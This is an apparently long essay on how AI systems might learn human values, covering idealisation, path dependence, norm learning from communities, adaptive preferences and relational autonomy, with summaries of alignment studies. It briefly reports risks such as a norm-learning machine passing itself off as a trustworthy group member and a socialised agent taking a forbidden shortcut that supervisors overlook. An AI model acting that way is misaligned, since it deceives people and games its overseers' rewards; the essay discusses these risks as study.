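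He later moved away from the isolated thinker. In *What is paul-boxing?*, he wrote that "the box part was never necessary", and that it is better to give a machine the indirect instruction to do whatever people want and to ask them when the time comes. A 2021 report he wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, sketches a version set in the real world. People living under an AI's protection choose whom to trust with the decision, such as themselves a day later. Those people choose in turn, and so on. Christiano said he would ideally like everyone in this chain to be indistinguishable from an ordinary person, so that nobody would think she existed only to settle an AI's goals. He was concerned that people in very strange surroundings might reach bad conclusions.

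The later version makes the surroundings more natural, but it brings back fashion, status and social pressure. Another problem, which Christiano acknowledges, is that someone late in the chain may realise that things went wrong much earlier but keep quiet, because her own world would never come about if the machine corrected the mistake.

### Who speaks first

The order of a person's experiences can affect the values she ends up with, even if she makes no factual mistakes. This is called path dependence. Suppose, for example, that Clara's view of what she owes to strangers lies on a scale from −1, where only family matters, to +1, where strangers matter just as much. She starts at 0. When she hears a speaker whose view is within 1 of hers, she moves halfway towards it. She ignores anyone whose view is further away.

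There are two speakers, at +0.8 and −0.8, and at the start she would listen to either. If she hears the speaker at +0.8 first, she moves to +0.4. The speaker at −0.8 is now 1.2 away, so she ignores him. If she hears the speaker at −0.8 first, she ends up at −0.4 and ignores the speaker at +0.8.

More discussion doesn't help. If Clara starts with the speaker at +0.8, her position after hearing each speaker n times is

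position = 0.8 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

This gives 0.4, then 0.6, then 0.7, approaching 0.8. The Clara who began with the other speaker approaches −0.8. Both Claras have heard the same two people say the same things equally often, and neither is rushed or inconsistent.

The result depends on how close a view has to be for Clara to listen. If she listened to anyone within 1.5, she would keep hearing both speakers and end up swinging between about +0.27 and −0.27, whoever had spoken first. An idealiser could therefore call her narrowness a bias and remove it, but people are sometimes right not to listen, such as to a cult recruiter. To choose the distance, an idealiser has to decide which influences count as learning and which as manipulation, and Clara's two later selves would probably disagree about the speakers they had ignored.

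### Which self to trust

This problem is central to *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021), which discusses the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some process of idealisation. Carlsmith had been inclined to accept this view. He illustrates path dependence with a social example. You meet Suzy, who admires the Stoics, and move to Delaware with her for her medical training, where you start reading Seneca and befriend libertarians. With a different partner, you might have ended up with a different philosophy.

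Full information could change a person more than the phrase suggests. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. This being can't explain the appeal to the present Carlsmith, but says it would be a terrible mistake to fill the world with happy puppies instead. It may have understood something precious, or it may simply have become alien. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns altruists into egoists. Before reading it, an altruist would call it brainwashing, but afterwards she would think it had opened her eyes.

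He considers three ways to pick out the right process. The first is to find a process that is privileged whatever the person thinks. Full information is the best candidate, but facts alone don't settle conflicts between the things someone cares about. The second is to use the process she favours now. But she may be torn about which process to use too, and may favour one that locks in her present errors. The third is to use the process her idealised self would favour. This is circular, and many processes would pass the test, including some kinds of brainwashing that leave the victim grateful.

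Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has automatic authority. He still finds such selves useful as advisers, and likes to imagine a civilisation of ghostly copies of himself that explores every question and reports back. But he has to decide how far to trust them, and he thinks that decision partly creates his values rather than only discovering them.

I think idealising a person would not remove all of society's influence, which is a problem for designers who want a fixed target. Someone must choose the process of idealisation before the machine can compute its result. If the designers choose it, their own upbringing influences everybody else's idealised values. If the person chooses it, her choice reflects a mind that other people have already helped to form. Someone brought up to obey her elders may well prefer a process in which elders make the final decision.

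### Convergence, averages and agreement

A defender of idealisation can hope, as Smith did, that enough reflection would lead everyone to the same values. Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect this. Many disagreements are about facts, so they should shrink as people learn more. He also argues that opposing hatreds, such as those between Israelis and Palestinians, tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. The mourning son in Bhubaneswar might give up his rule against eating chicken if he became convinced that his father had no soul to harm. But he might also keep the rule to honour his father, and no further fact would show that he was mistaken.

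Real discussions can move people's opinions closer together or further apart. In 2019, the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues gathered about 500 American voters for a long weekend of talks in mixed, moderated groups with balanced briefing papers. Afterwards, Republicans and Democrats were closer on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. In a 2005 experiment by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, about 60 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed politics in small groups with others from their own town. The two towns moved further apart, even in the opinions that people gave privately. The two events differed in many ways besides the mix of people, but they suggest that whether discussion produces agreement depends on who takes part and under what rules. An idealiser has to choose both. Both events lasted only hours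 or days, so they can't rule out convergence after a thousand years.

Another reply is to run many paths and take the average. With both orders equally likely, Clara's average is 0. This could be a tolerable compromise, since each of her later selves is close enough to 0 to listen to someone who held that view. But the average depends on how likely each path is. Suppose that seven in ten people in her village hold the view at +0.8 and the rest hold the one at −0.8, and that she keeps to whichever view she hears first. Her long-run average is then

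0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (−0.8) = 0.32

In a village with the opposite mix, the average is −0.32. The village's opinions therefore re-enter the average as probabilities. The designers could insist on equal weights, but they would then be choosing for themselves which views deserve consideration. Many values also have no midpoint. If a woman would become a nun on half of her paths and a mother of five on the other half, there is no average of the two lives that a machine could help her lead.

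The most promising reply is to act only where different paths of idealisation agree. Yudkowsky's proposal already includes a version of this, since the machine is supposed to leave options open when people's futures diverge. Carlsmith likewise thinks that hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. Such agreement is more useful for ruling things out than for choosing between good lives.

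The range of policies that both versions accept may also shrink as the extrapolation goes on. Suppose each version of Clara accepts any policy within a distance of 1 from her own view. After she has heard each speaker once, the two versions are at +0.4 and −0.4, and both accept anything between −0.6 and +0.6. After many rounds, they are near +0.8 and −0.8 and agree only on policies between −0.2 and +0.2, so in this example more reflection leaves the machine with fewer permitted policies.

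Agreement between paths is also weaker evidence when they all begin in the same society. If both speakers in Clara's village took it for granted that women should not own land, every version of her might agree with them, and only paths that include outsiders would show that she could have thought otherwise. A machine can do harm by waiting, since people may starve while it leaves their options open.

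A policy of acting only where the idealised versions of Peter agree would settle some questions. Nearly every version would want to know that the meat had gone bad. But depending on whom they had talked to, some would probably come to share unobserved meals gladly and others would come to resent the whole custom, so the machine would have to leave that decision to the actual Peter.

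## Can a machine learn values from a community?

Idealising Peter reintroduces the influence of his village, so designers might do better to start with the village. A machine could watch many people at once and learn what they have in common, where they differ and which rules they enforce. Researchers have built learners that do parts of this, mostly in games and simulations. The simplest learners pool everyone's behaviour as if it came from one person. More complex ones model rules, punishment and how a community changes its members.

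### Onions across a bridge

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (*Culturally-attuned AI*, 2025) suggest that a machine could learn a culture's values by observation, as a child does. To test this, they asked 190 White and 110 Latino adults in the United States to play a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two chefs work in adjoining kitchens, and each earns ten points for every onion soup delivered. The participant stood close to the onions, while the other chef had to walk much further to fetch them. The participant could save the other chef the walk by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but this left less time to make soup. Participants didn't know that the other chef was a computer program, which called for help every time it passed the bridge empty-handed.

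In the first one-minute round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants 0.14. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, or 0.24 pooled, so the gap of 0.10 onions was a moderate one of about 0.4 standard deviations. Group membership would account for only about 4% of the variation in sharing. If the scores followed bell curves, a random Latino participant would share more than a random White one about 61% of the time. The real scores can't have followed bell curves, because nobody can share fewer than zero onions and both standard deviations are larger than the averages. Many people must have shared little or nothing while a few shared a lot.

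The researchers cut the first round into 2,958 short sequences, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when they put it down. They used IRL to fit a separate reward function to each group. Relative to cooking, the agent trained on Latino players valued sharing more than the agent trained on White players did. This difference held in six new kitchens with different distances, without further training.

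The researchers then gave the agents a different problem, in which an agent with a regular income could keep its money or donate it, one unit at a time, to a poorer agent. Having money was worth 1 to each agent. The other agent having money was worth 0.27 to the Latino-trained agent and 0.08 to the White-trained one, and the Latino-trained agent donated more often. The researchers had decided by hand that an onion held by the other chef corresponds to money held by the other agent. No people played the donation game, so the experiment doesn't show whether Latino participants would also have given more money. Their behavior may not have carried over, since the Orma herders followed the rules of a harambee in one game and not in another. The reward functions may also exaggerate the difference, since Latino participants shared 1.7 times as many onions but the learned weights differ by a factor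 of 3.4.

It is also unclear how much of what the agents learned was culture. Men shared more than women, and Oliveira and colleagues report in an appendix that this difference was twice as large as the one between the ethnic groups. Men made up 48% of the Latino group but only 22% of the White group. If gender still had twice the effect of ethnicity after adjusting each for the other, this imbalance would account for about a third of the raw gap between the groups. The groups still differed significantly after the researchers controlled for gender, but the agents trained on the raw behaviour, so part of the apparent cultural difference in their reward functions is due to gender.

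A group average also leaves out how members influence one another. In the second round, participants moved to the harder side of the kitchen, and a random half of them had a partner who passed them onions. The participants who received this help shared roughly twice as much in the third round as in the first, while the others hardly changed. A minute of receiving help therefore made about as much difference to sharing as belonging to the other ethnic group. A reward function fitted to pooled data from the first round cannot represent this effect, because pooling treats the community as a single isolated person.

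In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) pool people in a similar way to train language models. For each of 62 questions from the World Values Survey, they took the most common answer in each of nine countries and rewrote it as a statement of that country's norms. They then rewarded a small model for agreeing with these statements and penalized it for contradicting them. When they trained one model for all nine countries, the average similarity between its answers and the survey results rose from about 72 to 83 out of 100. However, ordinary training on example answers reached 79, and the norms came from the same survey as the test. The reward is also the same for an opinion that 55% of a country holds as for one that 95% holds, so in the first case the model would learn to disagree with nearly half the country.

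### Several value systems in one society

A learner can avoid this by allowing a community to have more than one set of priorities. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe an algorithm that sorts people into clusters. It assumes that everyone roughly agrees on what each value means, for example on which of two car journeys is safer, but not on how much each value matters:

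value of a journey = w(arrival) × R(arrival) + w(safety) × R(safety) + w(comfort) × R(comfort)

The R terms are the same for the whole society. The weights add up to 1 and are the same for everyone in a cluster. People compare pairs of journeys, both overall and on each value separately. The algorithm assigns each person to the cluster whose weights best predict her choices, adjusts the weights and the R terms to fit, and repeats. It favours solutions in which the clusters disagree with one another, to avoid ending up with one cluster per person.

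In a driving simulation with 28 artificial agents and 14 sets of weights, the algorithm found four to six clusters, which correctly predicted 91% of the agents' comparisons. The two most similar clusters disagreed about only 4% of comparisons, so some divisions were very fine. This was an easy test, because the agents were programs whose preferences followed the formula exactly. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, applied the clustering to real travellers. The largest cluster, of about 262 people, put 92% of its weight on comfort, while another, of about 88, put 70% on time. The average of these two clusters would put about three-quarters of the weight on comfort and would serve the people in a hurry badly. With three clusters, the method predicted 85% of people's choices, more than a single set of weights could.

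The assumption that people agree on what a value means is reasonable for speed and perhaps for comfort. It would fail for the mourning son, because people in Chicago and Bhubaneswar don't agree on what honouring a father involves. The clusters also only group people with similar priorities, who may never have met, and the model doesn't include what people expect of one another. Anna and Peter made the same choices in public, so the algorithm would put them in the same cluster.

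### Restraint as evidence of a rule

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a learner that looks for rules instead. It assumes that the members of a community share some norms, and infers which ones from their behavior. When people act in a way their own desires don't explain, it counts this as evidence of a norm. It weighs the evidence much as the girl did when her parents scolded her for making a mess, except that it learns from what others do rather than from being corrected.

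Suppose a newcomer to a village sees hungry people walk past ripe apples on somebody else's land. A hungry person would leave the apples alone 90% of the time if there were a rule against taking them, and 20% of the time if there weren't. The newcomer starts with a 5% probability that the rule exists, which is odds of 1 to 19. Each person who walks past multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. The probability rises to 83% after three people and 96% after four.

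This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that norms are shared. If the newcomer thought that each villager might have a private rule, seeing four people walk past once each would raise the probability of a rule to only 19% for each of them. The learner also needs information about what people want, because walking past apples is no evidence of a rule in a village where nobody likes apples. In the simulation, it started with the information that everyone wanted them. With real people, it would face the same problem as with Anna and Peter, although a restraint shared by many people with different tastes is more likely to be a norm than one person's restraint.

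The simulated agents ate apples, which grew back more slowly when the nearby river was dirty. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including a ban on taking apples from other agents' land and a duty for the cleaner to clean the river. The newcomer had 68 possible norms to consider. After 300 steps it had learned about 83% of the real ones, while earlier methods that learned by trial and error had needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it believed in were real, which works out to roughly nine false norms alongside four of the five real ones.

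Some of the mistakes were easy to explain. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% polluted, and concluded that moving then was forbidden. The newcomer also often missed the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand them over and frequently failed, which the newcomer took to mean that there was no such duty. A person watching the chase would probably have guessed that the farmer was trying to pay.

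Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also let old agents die and replaced them with new ones. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, because everyone always followed it. The duties of a particular job disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps, because a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. The Bandongo's duties to particular relatives are hard to learn by watching for much the same reason.

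### Forty-eight invented norms

The agents in that simulation never punished one another. They complied because the researchers had given them a built-in penalty for breaking any norm they believed in. People do punish one another, often by ignoring an offender without saying why, so a newcomer has to work out what went wrong. Normative competence is the ability to infer from interaction which norms a community enforces, and to act on them. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models have it.

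Two models discussed difficult exam questions with a newcomer, a small model that gave better answers when it could read the others' reasoning. The group had a hidden norm, which the researchers chose from 48 invented ones, such as including a tick symbol, ending with "(end)" or writing "prablix" instead of "answer". If the newcomer's latest message broke the norm, the others replied only "No response." At first the newcomer mostly watched, and later it mostly took part.

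A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten discussions largely failed to follow the norm, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, a much more capable model. This is less surprising given that it was instructed to find ways to restart the conversation if the others wouldn't engage, but wasn't told that the group might have a norm.

The researchers then added a second model that rewrote the newcomer's messages before they were sent. The most successful version asked this model to match the style of past conversations, and its messages followed the norm about 61% of the time. Asking the model to state the norm first and then apply it produced rates from 6% to 63%, depending on the model used. Norms that required a single symbol were fairly easy to follow, but hardly any messages used the word "true" exactly twice when the norm required it.

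Much of this success came from indiscriminate copying. Wynn and colleagues gave individual members of the group habits that nobody enforced, and the models copied those along with the norm. One model correctly listed a lightning symbol as a requirement for messages, but also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Children over-imitate too, but they do it less when it puts them at a disadvantage. The models kept copying even when the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the other members long-winded habits such as opening with a sonnet. They did worse at both the norm and the exam questions, apparently because they ran out of room. The scores of the best model, Gemma 4 31B, fell by more than half.

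Copying every habit makes sense when it takes little effort and the penalty for a mistake is high, but it doesn't reveal which habits matter. A newcomer that uses all four markers and gets an answer has learned nothing about which one the group requires. If it leaves out two of them and still gets an answer, the required marker must be one of the other two, and one more test will show which. The newcomer would be ignored at most twice. The models didn't experiment this way, and the rewriting step gave them little reason to.

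These results probably understate what a current model could do in a real community. The models that the paper compares in most detail are small by current standards, and the largest did best. The researchers also made the norms arbitrary so that the models' training data couldn't help, whereas a model in Bhubaneswar could draw on the writing about Hindu mourning in its training data. But written sources won't cover the customs of one office or one family, and a machine that works there will have to learn them as the newcomer did.

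### Rules with no obvious point

Real communities have many norms that look as arbitrary as these. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule silly if it has no discernible direct effect on welfare, as with many rules about dress and greetings. They argue that silly rules help people find out whether a community enforces its important ones. In their simulations, groups whose silly rules were not too burdensome held together better after something shook members' confidence in enforcement.

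Suppose a newcomer to a village wants to know whether the villagers enforce their rules, but thefts are rare. If punishment after an offence is three times as likely in a village that enforces its rules as in one that doesn't, seeing one thief punished raises her estimate that this village does from 50% to 75%. If she also sees two people told off for wearing the wrong hat, her estimate rises to 96%. The hat cases count as evidence about theft only if people who are strict about hats also tend to be strict about theft.

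Silly rules can give a group practice as well as information. In the foraging game of *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), agents had to learn to avoid a poisonous berry and to punish others for eating it. They learned this better when their group also had a taboo on a harmless berry. Silly rules can also arise without any punishment. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan grouped three learners that began with no norms, the learners converged on a shared set of rules, many of which served no purpose.

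A value learner that discarded pointless-looking rules as noise would therefore lose useful evidence about the community. It would also need a way to tell which rules are pointless, since an outsider might wrongly think the rule against the mourning son's haircut is.

### What a fuller model would include

In Leibo and colleagues' theory of appropriateness, norms are usually arbitrary. Behaviour is normative when a community, by convention, encourages it or discourages the alternatives, so norms can differ between settings and change quickly. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be out of place in a customer-service chat. A designer who accepted this theory would have a machine learn what is appropriate in each setting, and would not expect to find one set of values behind all these norms. The theory fits Peter better than Anna, who shares when nobody is there to approve. Its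 defenders can reply that years of approval gave her the habit, but then it is hard to think of any generous act that would count against the theory.

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Ryan Lowe and colleagues argue that utility functions, preference rankings and unstructured text are all poor ways to represent what people value. They propose "thick" models, with more structure, that would separate lasting values from passing wants, record how a choice depends on other people, and let a machine apply a value to a new kind of case. A thin record of Peter would show that he shares 73% of the time in public, while a thick one might add that he does so because his neighbours expect it, and that he would still vote to keep the custom. They also argue that aligning a machine with the organisation that runs it is not enough, because that organisation's goals may conflict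 with what other people value.

A thicker model of values needs more detail, and someone would have to ask people for much of it. Oliver Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried a version of this in 2024 with 500 Americans. A chatbot interviewed them about how ChatGPT should respond to divisive questions, such as a request for advice about abortion, to identify the values behind their answers. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in that situation. About 89% thought the overall result was fair, even if other participants had not judged their value the wisest. This is encouraging, but it measures satisfaction with the procedure in one country, and people can be satisfied with an interview that gets their values wrong.

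### What later training can undo

Even if a machine learns a community's values well, its developers may later retrain it for another purpose. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model this retraining as evolutionary selection, in which developers in effect copy the agents that do well and discard the rest. An agent repeatedly chooses between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. Within a generation, the rewarded action is the same for every copy of the agent. Copies that chose it leave a fixed number of descendants, and the others leave none.

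If a share p of the copies chooses the task and each successful copy leaves m descendants, the population's long-run growth rate is

growth rate = 0.8 × ln(p) + 0.2 × ln(1 − p) + ln(m)

This is highest when p is 0.8. The table shows what happens when each successful copy leaves three descendants.

| Share choosing the task | Chance that a given copy succeeds | Average growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
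| 50% | 50% | × 1.50 |
| 80% | 68% | × 1.82 |
| 95% | 77% | × 1.58 |
| 100% | 80% | dies out |

A single copy does best by always choosing the task, but if every copy does this, the population disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct instead. This result depends on all the copies facing the same conditions. If each copy had its own independent 80% chance of finding the task rewarded, the population would grow fastest when they all chose the task.

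A designer could instead give the agent a fixed trade-off between the task and the rule. Brennan and colleagues show that a valuable enough task then outweighs the rule, even in situations where people never reward breaking it. They prefer an agent that counts how often people have rewarded each action in each situation and matches those frequencies, a process they call socialisation.

Suppose an agent has met a situation 98 times, and people have rewarded it each time for following a rule. If it began with one imaginary reward for each action, it now follows the rule 99 times out of 100. Its developers then train it in an environment that rewards only the task. After 98 such cases, it is as likely to break the rule as to follow it. Twice as much socialisation would take twice as much training to reverse, which is reassuring, but the agent already breaks the rule 11% of the time after only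 11 cases. An agent that remembers only its last 50 cases reaches even odds after 25, no matter how long people had socialised it.

Developers could build in an absolute prohibition, which later training would not weaken. But if they had chosen the wrong rule, experience could not correct it. Brennan and colleagues therefore think prohibitions suit cases where a single violation would be disastrous and the right conduct is clear in advance.

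Brennan and colleagues' evidence comes from mathematics and experiments with small neural networks, so it is uncertain how far it applies to language models. Matching the frequency of rewards is also a strange way to learn values, because if supervisors overlook a forbidden shortcut one time in ten and reward the agent for the result, a fully socialised agent will take the shortcut one time in ten. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed environment can socialise an agent just as effectively as a good one.

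### Fitting in and being good

The same objection applies to every learner that takes its values from a community. A machine that fits in perfectly will be as honest or dishonest as the people around it. Oliveira and colleagues accept that their agents could pick up prejudices from the people they observe, and suggest filters to block behaviour that breaks the law or the principles of the wider society. These filters replace the standards of one community with those of a larger one, which may be an improvement, but the objection applies to the larger community too.

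Part of the answer is that a machine can learn a norm without obeying it. In the model by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, an agent's reward for an action that breaks a possible norm is

adjusted reward = own reward − P(the norm is in force) × cost of breaking it

The agent learns from the community how probable it is that a norm exists, while its designers set the penalty for breaking it. They could set a high penalty for a rule about queuing and none for a rule about cheating strangers, and the agent would understand both rules equally well. Even a machine that opposes a norm needs to know that the norm exists, if only to predict how people will react. But the community's behaviour doesn't tell the designers what penalties to set, so they need another source. Wynn and colleagues also warn that a machine skilled at learning norms could use them to pass as a trustworthy member of a group.

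A more ambitious answer is to have the machine learn what the rules are for. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes treating a rule as a stored answer to the question of what the people it affects would agree to. In ordinary cases the machine follows the rule instead of working out an agreement each time. When circumstances change, it can return to the question. For example, a sign that reserves a road for emergency vehicles may no longer matter once the emergency is over. If a disease began to spread through shared meat in Peter's village, a machine that had only learned to fit in would keep handing out meat, but one that asked what the villagers would agree to would probably suggest stopping, which most of them would presumably welcome.

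I think this is the best of the answers, because communities change their rules by arguing about what the rules are for, and a machine that learned only the current rules would miss that part of their life. Someone still has to decide whose agreement counts. Suppose the villagers share food with one another but never with the herders who camp outside the village each winter. A machine that watched the village would learn that the herders have no claim to a share. If it asked everyone the rule affects, it would have to include the herders, but it could not learn to do so from the villagers' behaviour.

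## Does the social origin of a value count against it?

Suppose villagers learn from their parents to feed one another and to give nothing to herders. An outsider might admire the first rule and condemn the second, but the villagers learned both in the same way, so the second can't be bad simply because they learned it from their parents. How a value arose is a separate question from how much weight it deserves, and philosophers call judging a belief only by its source the genetic fallacy.

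Where a value comes from can still affect how far to trust it. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) discusses Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, she thought the beatings were painful and bad, but still "a part of women's lot in life". A learner that observed her in those years would have to decide how much weight to give her acceptance.

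Suppose that four in five girls in Vasanti's town would grow up accepting such beatings whether or not the beatings were acceptable. Learning that Vasanti accepts them then multiplies the odds that they are acceptable by 0.8 / 0.8, or 1, so the odds stay the same. Her upbringing removes a reason to trust her view, but it gives no reason to believe the opposite. The same is true of a man in Chicago whose upbringing would have made him condemn the beatings whether or not they were acceptable. To choose between the two views, a learner needs other evidence, such as what beatings do to people.

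### Wanting what one can get

In a fable by La Fontaine, a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are too green to eat. Elster, in the title chapter of *Sour Grapes*, calls this adaptive preference formation and uses it to criticize utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By the fox's own account, he loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, but he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them.

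Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen apply the idea to poverty. Gabriel quotes Sen's remark that people who have had little hope in life may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than people who grew up in comfort. A simple formula shows how this could mislead a machine that sends help to whoever is least satisfied:

complaint = (1 − a) × (w − f)

Here w is how good a life the person would want if everything were possible, f is the best she can get, and a is how far she has adapted, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If Vasanti's w is 10, her f is 2 and her a is 0.9, her complaint is 0.8. A rich neighbour also wants 10, but can get 9 and has not adapted at all. The neighbour's complaint is 1, so the machine would help the neighbour first. If Vasanti adapted completely, her complaint would be zero however badly her husband treated her. The preface to Elster's *Sour Grapes*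 describes this limiting case, in which anything we do will satisfy her, so an instruction to satisfy her gives no guidance.

However, it is sometimes sensible for people to adjust what they want to what they can get. A painter who goes blind and takes up music instead has not deceived himself. Elster prints the fable of the fox and the grapes next to the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer for the serenity to accept what one cannot change. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many such preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing.

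Elster distrusts the process that forms adaptive preferences, which he thinks is unconscious. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out that his definition makes no reference to an objective idea of wellbeing. If Vasanti had deliberately accepted a marriage she couldn't leave, her preference would not be adaptive in his sense. Nussbaum also looks at what the person has come to accept. She lists central capabilities that she thinks every society should secure, including safety from violence, and admits that the list conflicts with what many women have wanted for themselves. She limits the paternalism by asking only that women have the option, so a woman with a safe place to go may still decide to stay.

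A learner could look for adaptation by asking Vasanti what she would want for a niece about to marry, because she has less need to reconcile herself to the niece's future, which is still open. If she hoped for a husband who wouldn't hit the girl, her acceptance of her own beatings would look like resignation. If she said the niece should expect beatings too, she might have absorbed the norm more deeply, and the question would not have revealed any other wish.

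### No earlier self to consult

Communitarian philosophers deny that Vasanti has a set of real wishes that she would have had if society had left her alone. In "Atomism" (1979), Charles Taylor argued that people become free individuals only in a certain kind of society. Michael Sandel's *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982) criticises the idea of an "unencumbered self" that stands apart from all its ties and chooses among them. Without family, language or religion, Vasanti would hardly have wishes at all, so there would be no purer ones for a machine to discover. On this view, a value's social origin may even count in its favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on communitarianism says that communities shape our moral judgements and ought to.

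Taylor and Sandel were arguing mainly with the liberal philosopher John Rawls, who agreed with them more than his critics sometimes suggested. LittleSis' *Communitarianism* quotes his remark that "only in the social union is the individual complete". They disagreed mainly about whether people can step back from their aims, and less about where those aims come from. Vasanti couldn't have stepped back from everything at once, but she could have questioned the beatings while relying on other things her upbringing had taught her, such as that a husband should look after his wife.

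Taylor argues that someone who claims a right to choose her own life must think the ability to choose is valuable, and so must think it good for people to develop it. Since people can develop it only in a suitable society, she has an obligation to help sustain one. This argument does not support tradition as such, and it counts against a family that teaches girls never to question their husbands.

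Members of a community also disagree with each other. Vasanti eventually left her husband. Her brothers lent her money, and she later joined SEWA, a union of poor self-employed women. Its bank lent her enough to repay them. Her husband, her brothers and the union all belonged to her society, so an instruction to respect her community's values would not have settled whose side a machine should take.

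### Being able to question it

A middle position is best known as relational autonomy, after Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's 2000 collection *Relational Autonomy*. Philosophers who hold it accept that other people form everyone's values, and they ask which kinds of upbringing and surroundings leave a person able to question those values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several tests, and the table applies five of them to Vasanti while she stayed.

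| Philosopher | What autonomy requires | Was Vasanti's choice to stay autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| Uma Narayan | A normal adult mind and no outright coercion | Yes, unless the beatings kept her there |
| John Christman | She would not feel alienated from the preference if she reflected on how it arose | It depends on her reaction |
| Marilyn Friedman | She endorses the preference on reflection | Perhaps, but to a lesser degree than if she rejected such norms |
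| Andrea Westlund | She can answer for her commitment when others question it | It depends on what she would say |
| Marina Oshana | She has real power over the main decisions in her life | Probably not |

Tests based on reflection work poorly for people who have thoroughly absorbed a norm. Paul Benson objects to Christman that such a person might see nothing wrong with how she acquired it. Susan Wolf's example is JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up sharing his father's values and wholeheartedly endorses his own cruelty. Wolf concludes that JoJo is not free, because his upbringing has destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong. A machine that used her test would already need a way to distinguish right from wrong.

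Oshana's test avoids this problem because it looks at the person's circumstances. But Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues that defining autonomy to include good social conditions has perverse results, especially when we use autonomy to limit paternalism. If Vasanti's oppression means that she isn't autonomous, other people have less reason to respect her choices. Oppressed people would then have less protection against interference than others.

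A learner could use the conditions that matter to these philosophers as evidence, without judging whether anyone is autonomous. It could find out whether Vasanti has met women who live differently, whether she can object without being punished, and whether she has anywhere to go. Diana Meyers describes education programmes on female genital cutting that address the first condition. One invited women to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture.

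Vasanti had more choice under SEWA's influence than before, even if one social influence had just replaced another. With an income and allies, she could have gone back to her husband, whereas earlier she could hardly leave him. A preference deserves more weight when the person keeps it despite having real alternatives, and also when she can describe what she gives up for it. Narayan writes about the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They say plainly that this limits their education and movement, and they also explain what they gain from it, such as a reputation for propriety. A machine should be slower to discount their choice than Vasanti's resignation, even if its designers dislike both.

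### What a relativist and a realist would tell the machine

A moral relativist holds that the beatings are right or wrong only by the standards of some society. Relativism doesn't follow from the fact that societies form values. Children learn arithmetic from other people too, and a school that taught that 7 × 8 is 54 would be teaching them a mistake. A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Realism doesn't follow from the evidence either, since the approval of helpfulness and bravery that researchers find across societies could be a shared habit.

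The relativist would tell a learner to find out the standards of Vasanti's society and advise her by them. The learner would first have to decide which society is hers. Her husband's circle may have tolerated the beatings, but Indian law made a husband's cruelty a crime in 1983. A relativist can criticise a custom by appealing to other standards in the same society, but has no grounds for criticising it if all of that society's standards support it.

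The realist would tell the learner to treat people's moral judgements as measurements that can be wrong. It should give less weight to people who benefit from the practice, and it shouldn't be impressed by numbers alone. If everyone's errors are equally large on average and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the judgements of n people contain as much information as those of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

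independent people. A thousand neighbours with a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all grew up hearing the same sermons, are worth about two independent judges. The difficulty is that nobody can measure these errors directly without already knowing the moral truth.

Gabriel thinks the dispute between moral realists and relativists matters little for AI, because in practice a machine would have to align with beliefs about value, not with value itself. He adds that even without moral facts, it could be wise to respect a community's moral beliefs, since they help people cooperate. He is right that a machine built on either view would start from the same beliefs. But where most people condone wife-beating, a machine built on relativism would accept the majority's view, while one built on realism may conclude that the minority is right.

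### Could a machine have recognised abolition as progress?

A machine that learned from what British merchants and politicians did in 1700 would have concluded that slave trading was a respectable business. About 390,000 people signed petitions against the trade in 1792, and Parliament banned it in 1807 and abolished slavery in most of the empire from 1834. A machine learning from the British public in 1840 would have concluded that slavery was wrong. It is harder to say whether either machine could have known that this change was an improvement and not just a change in fashion.

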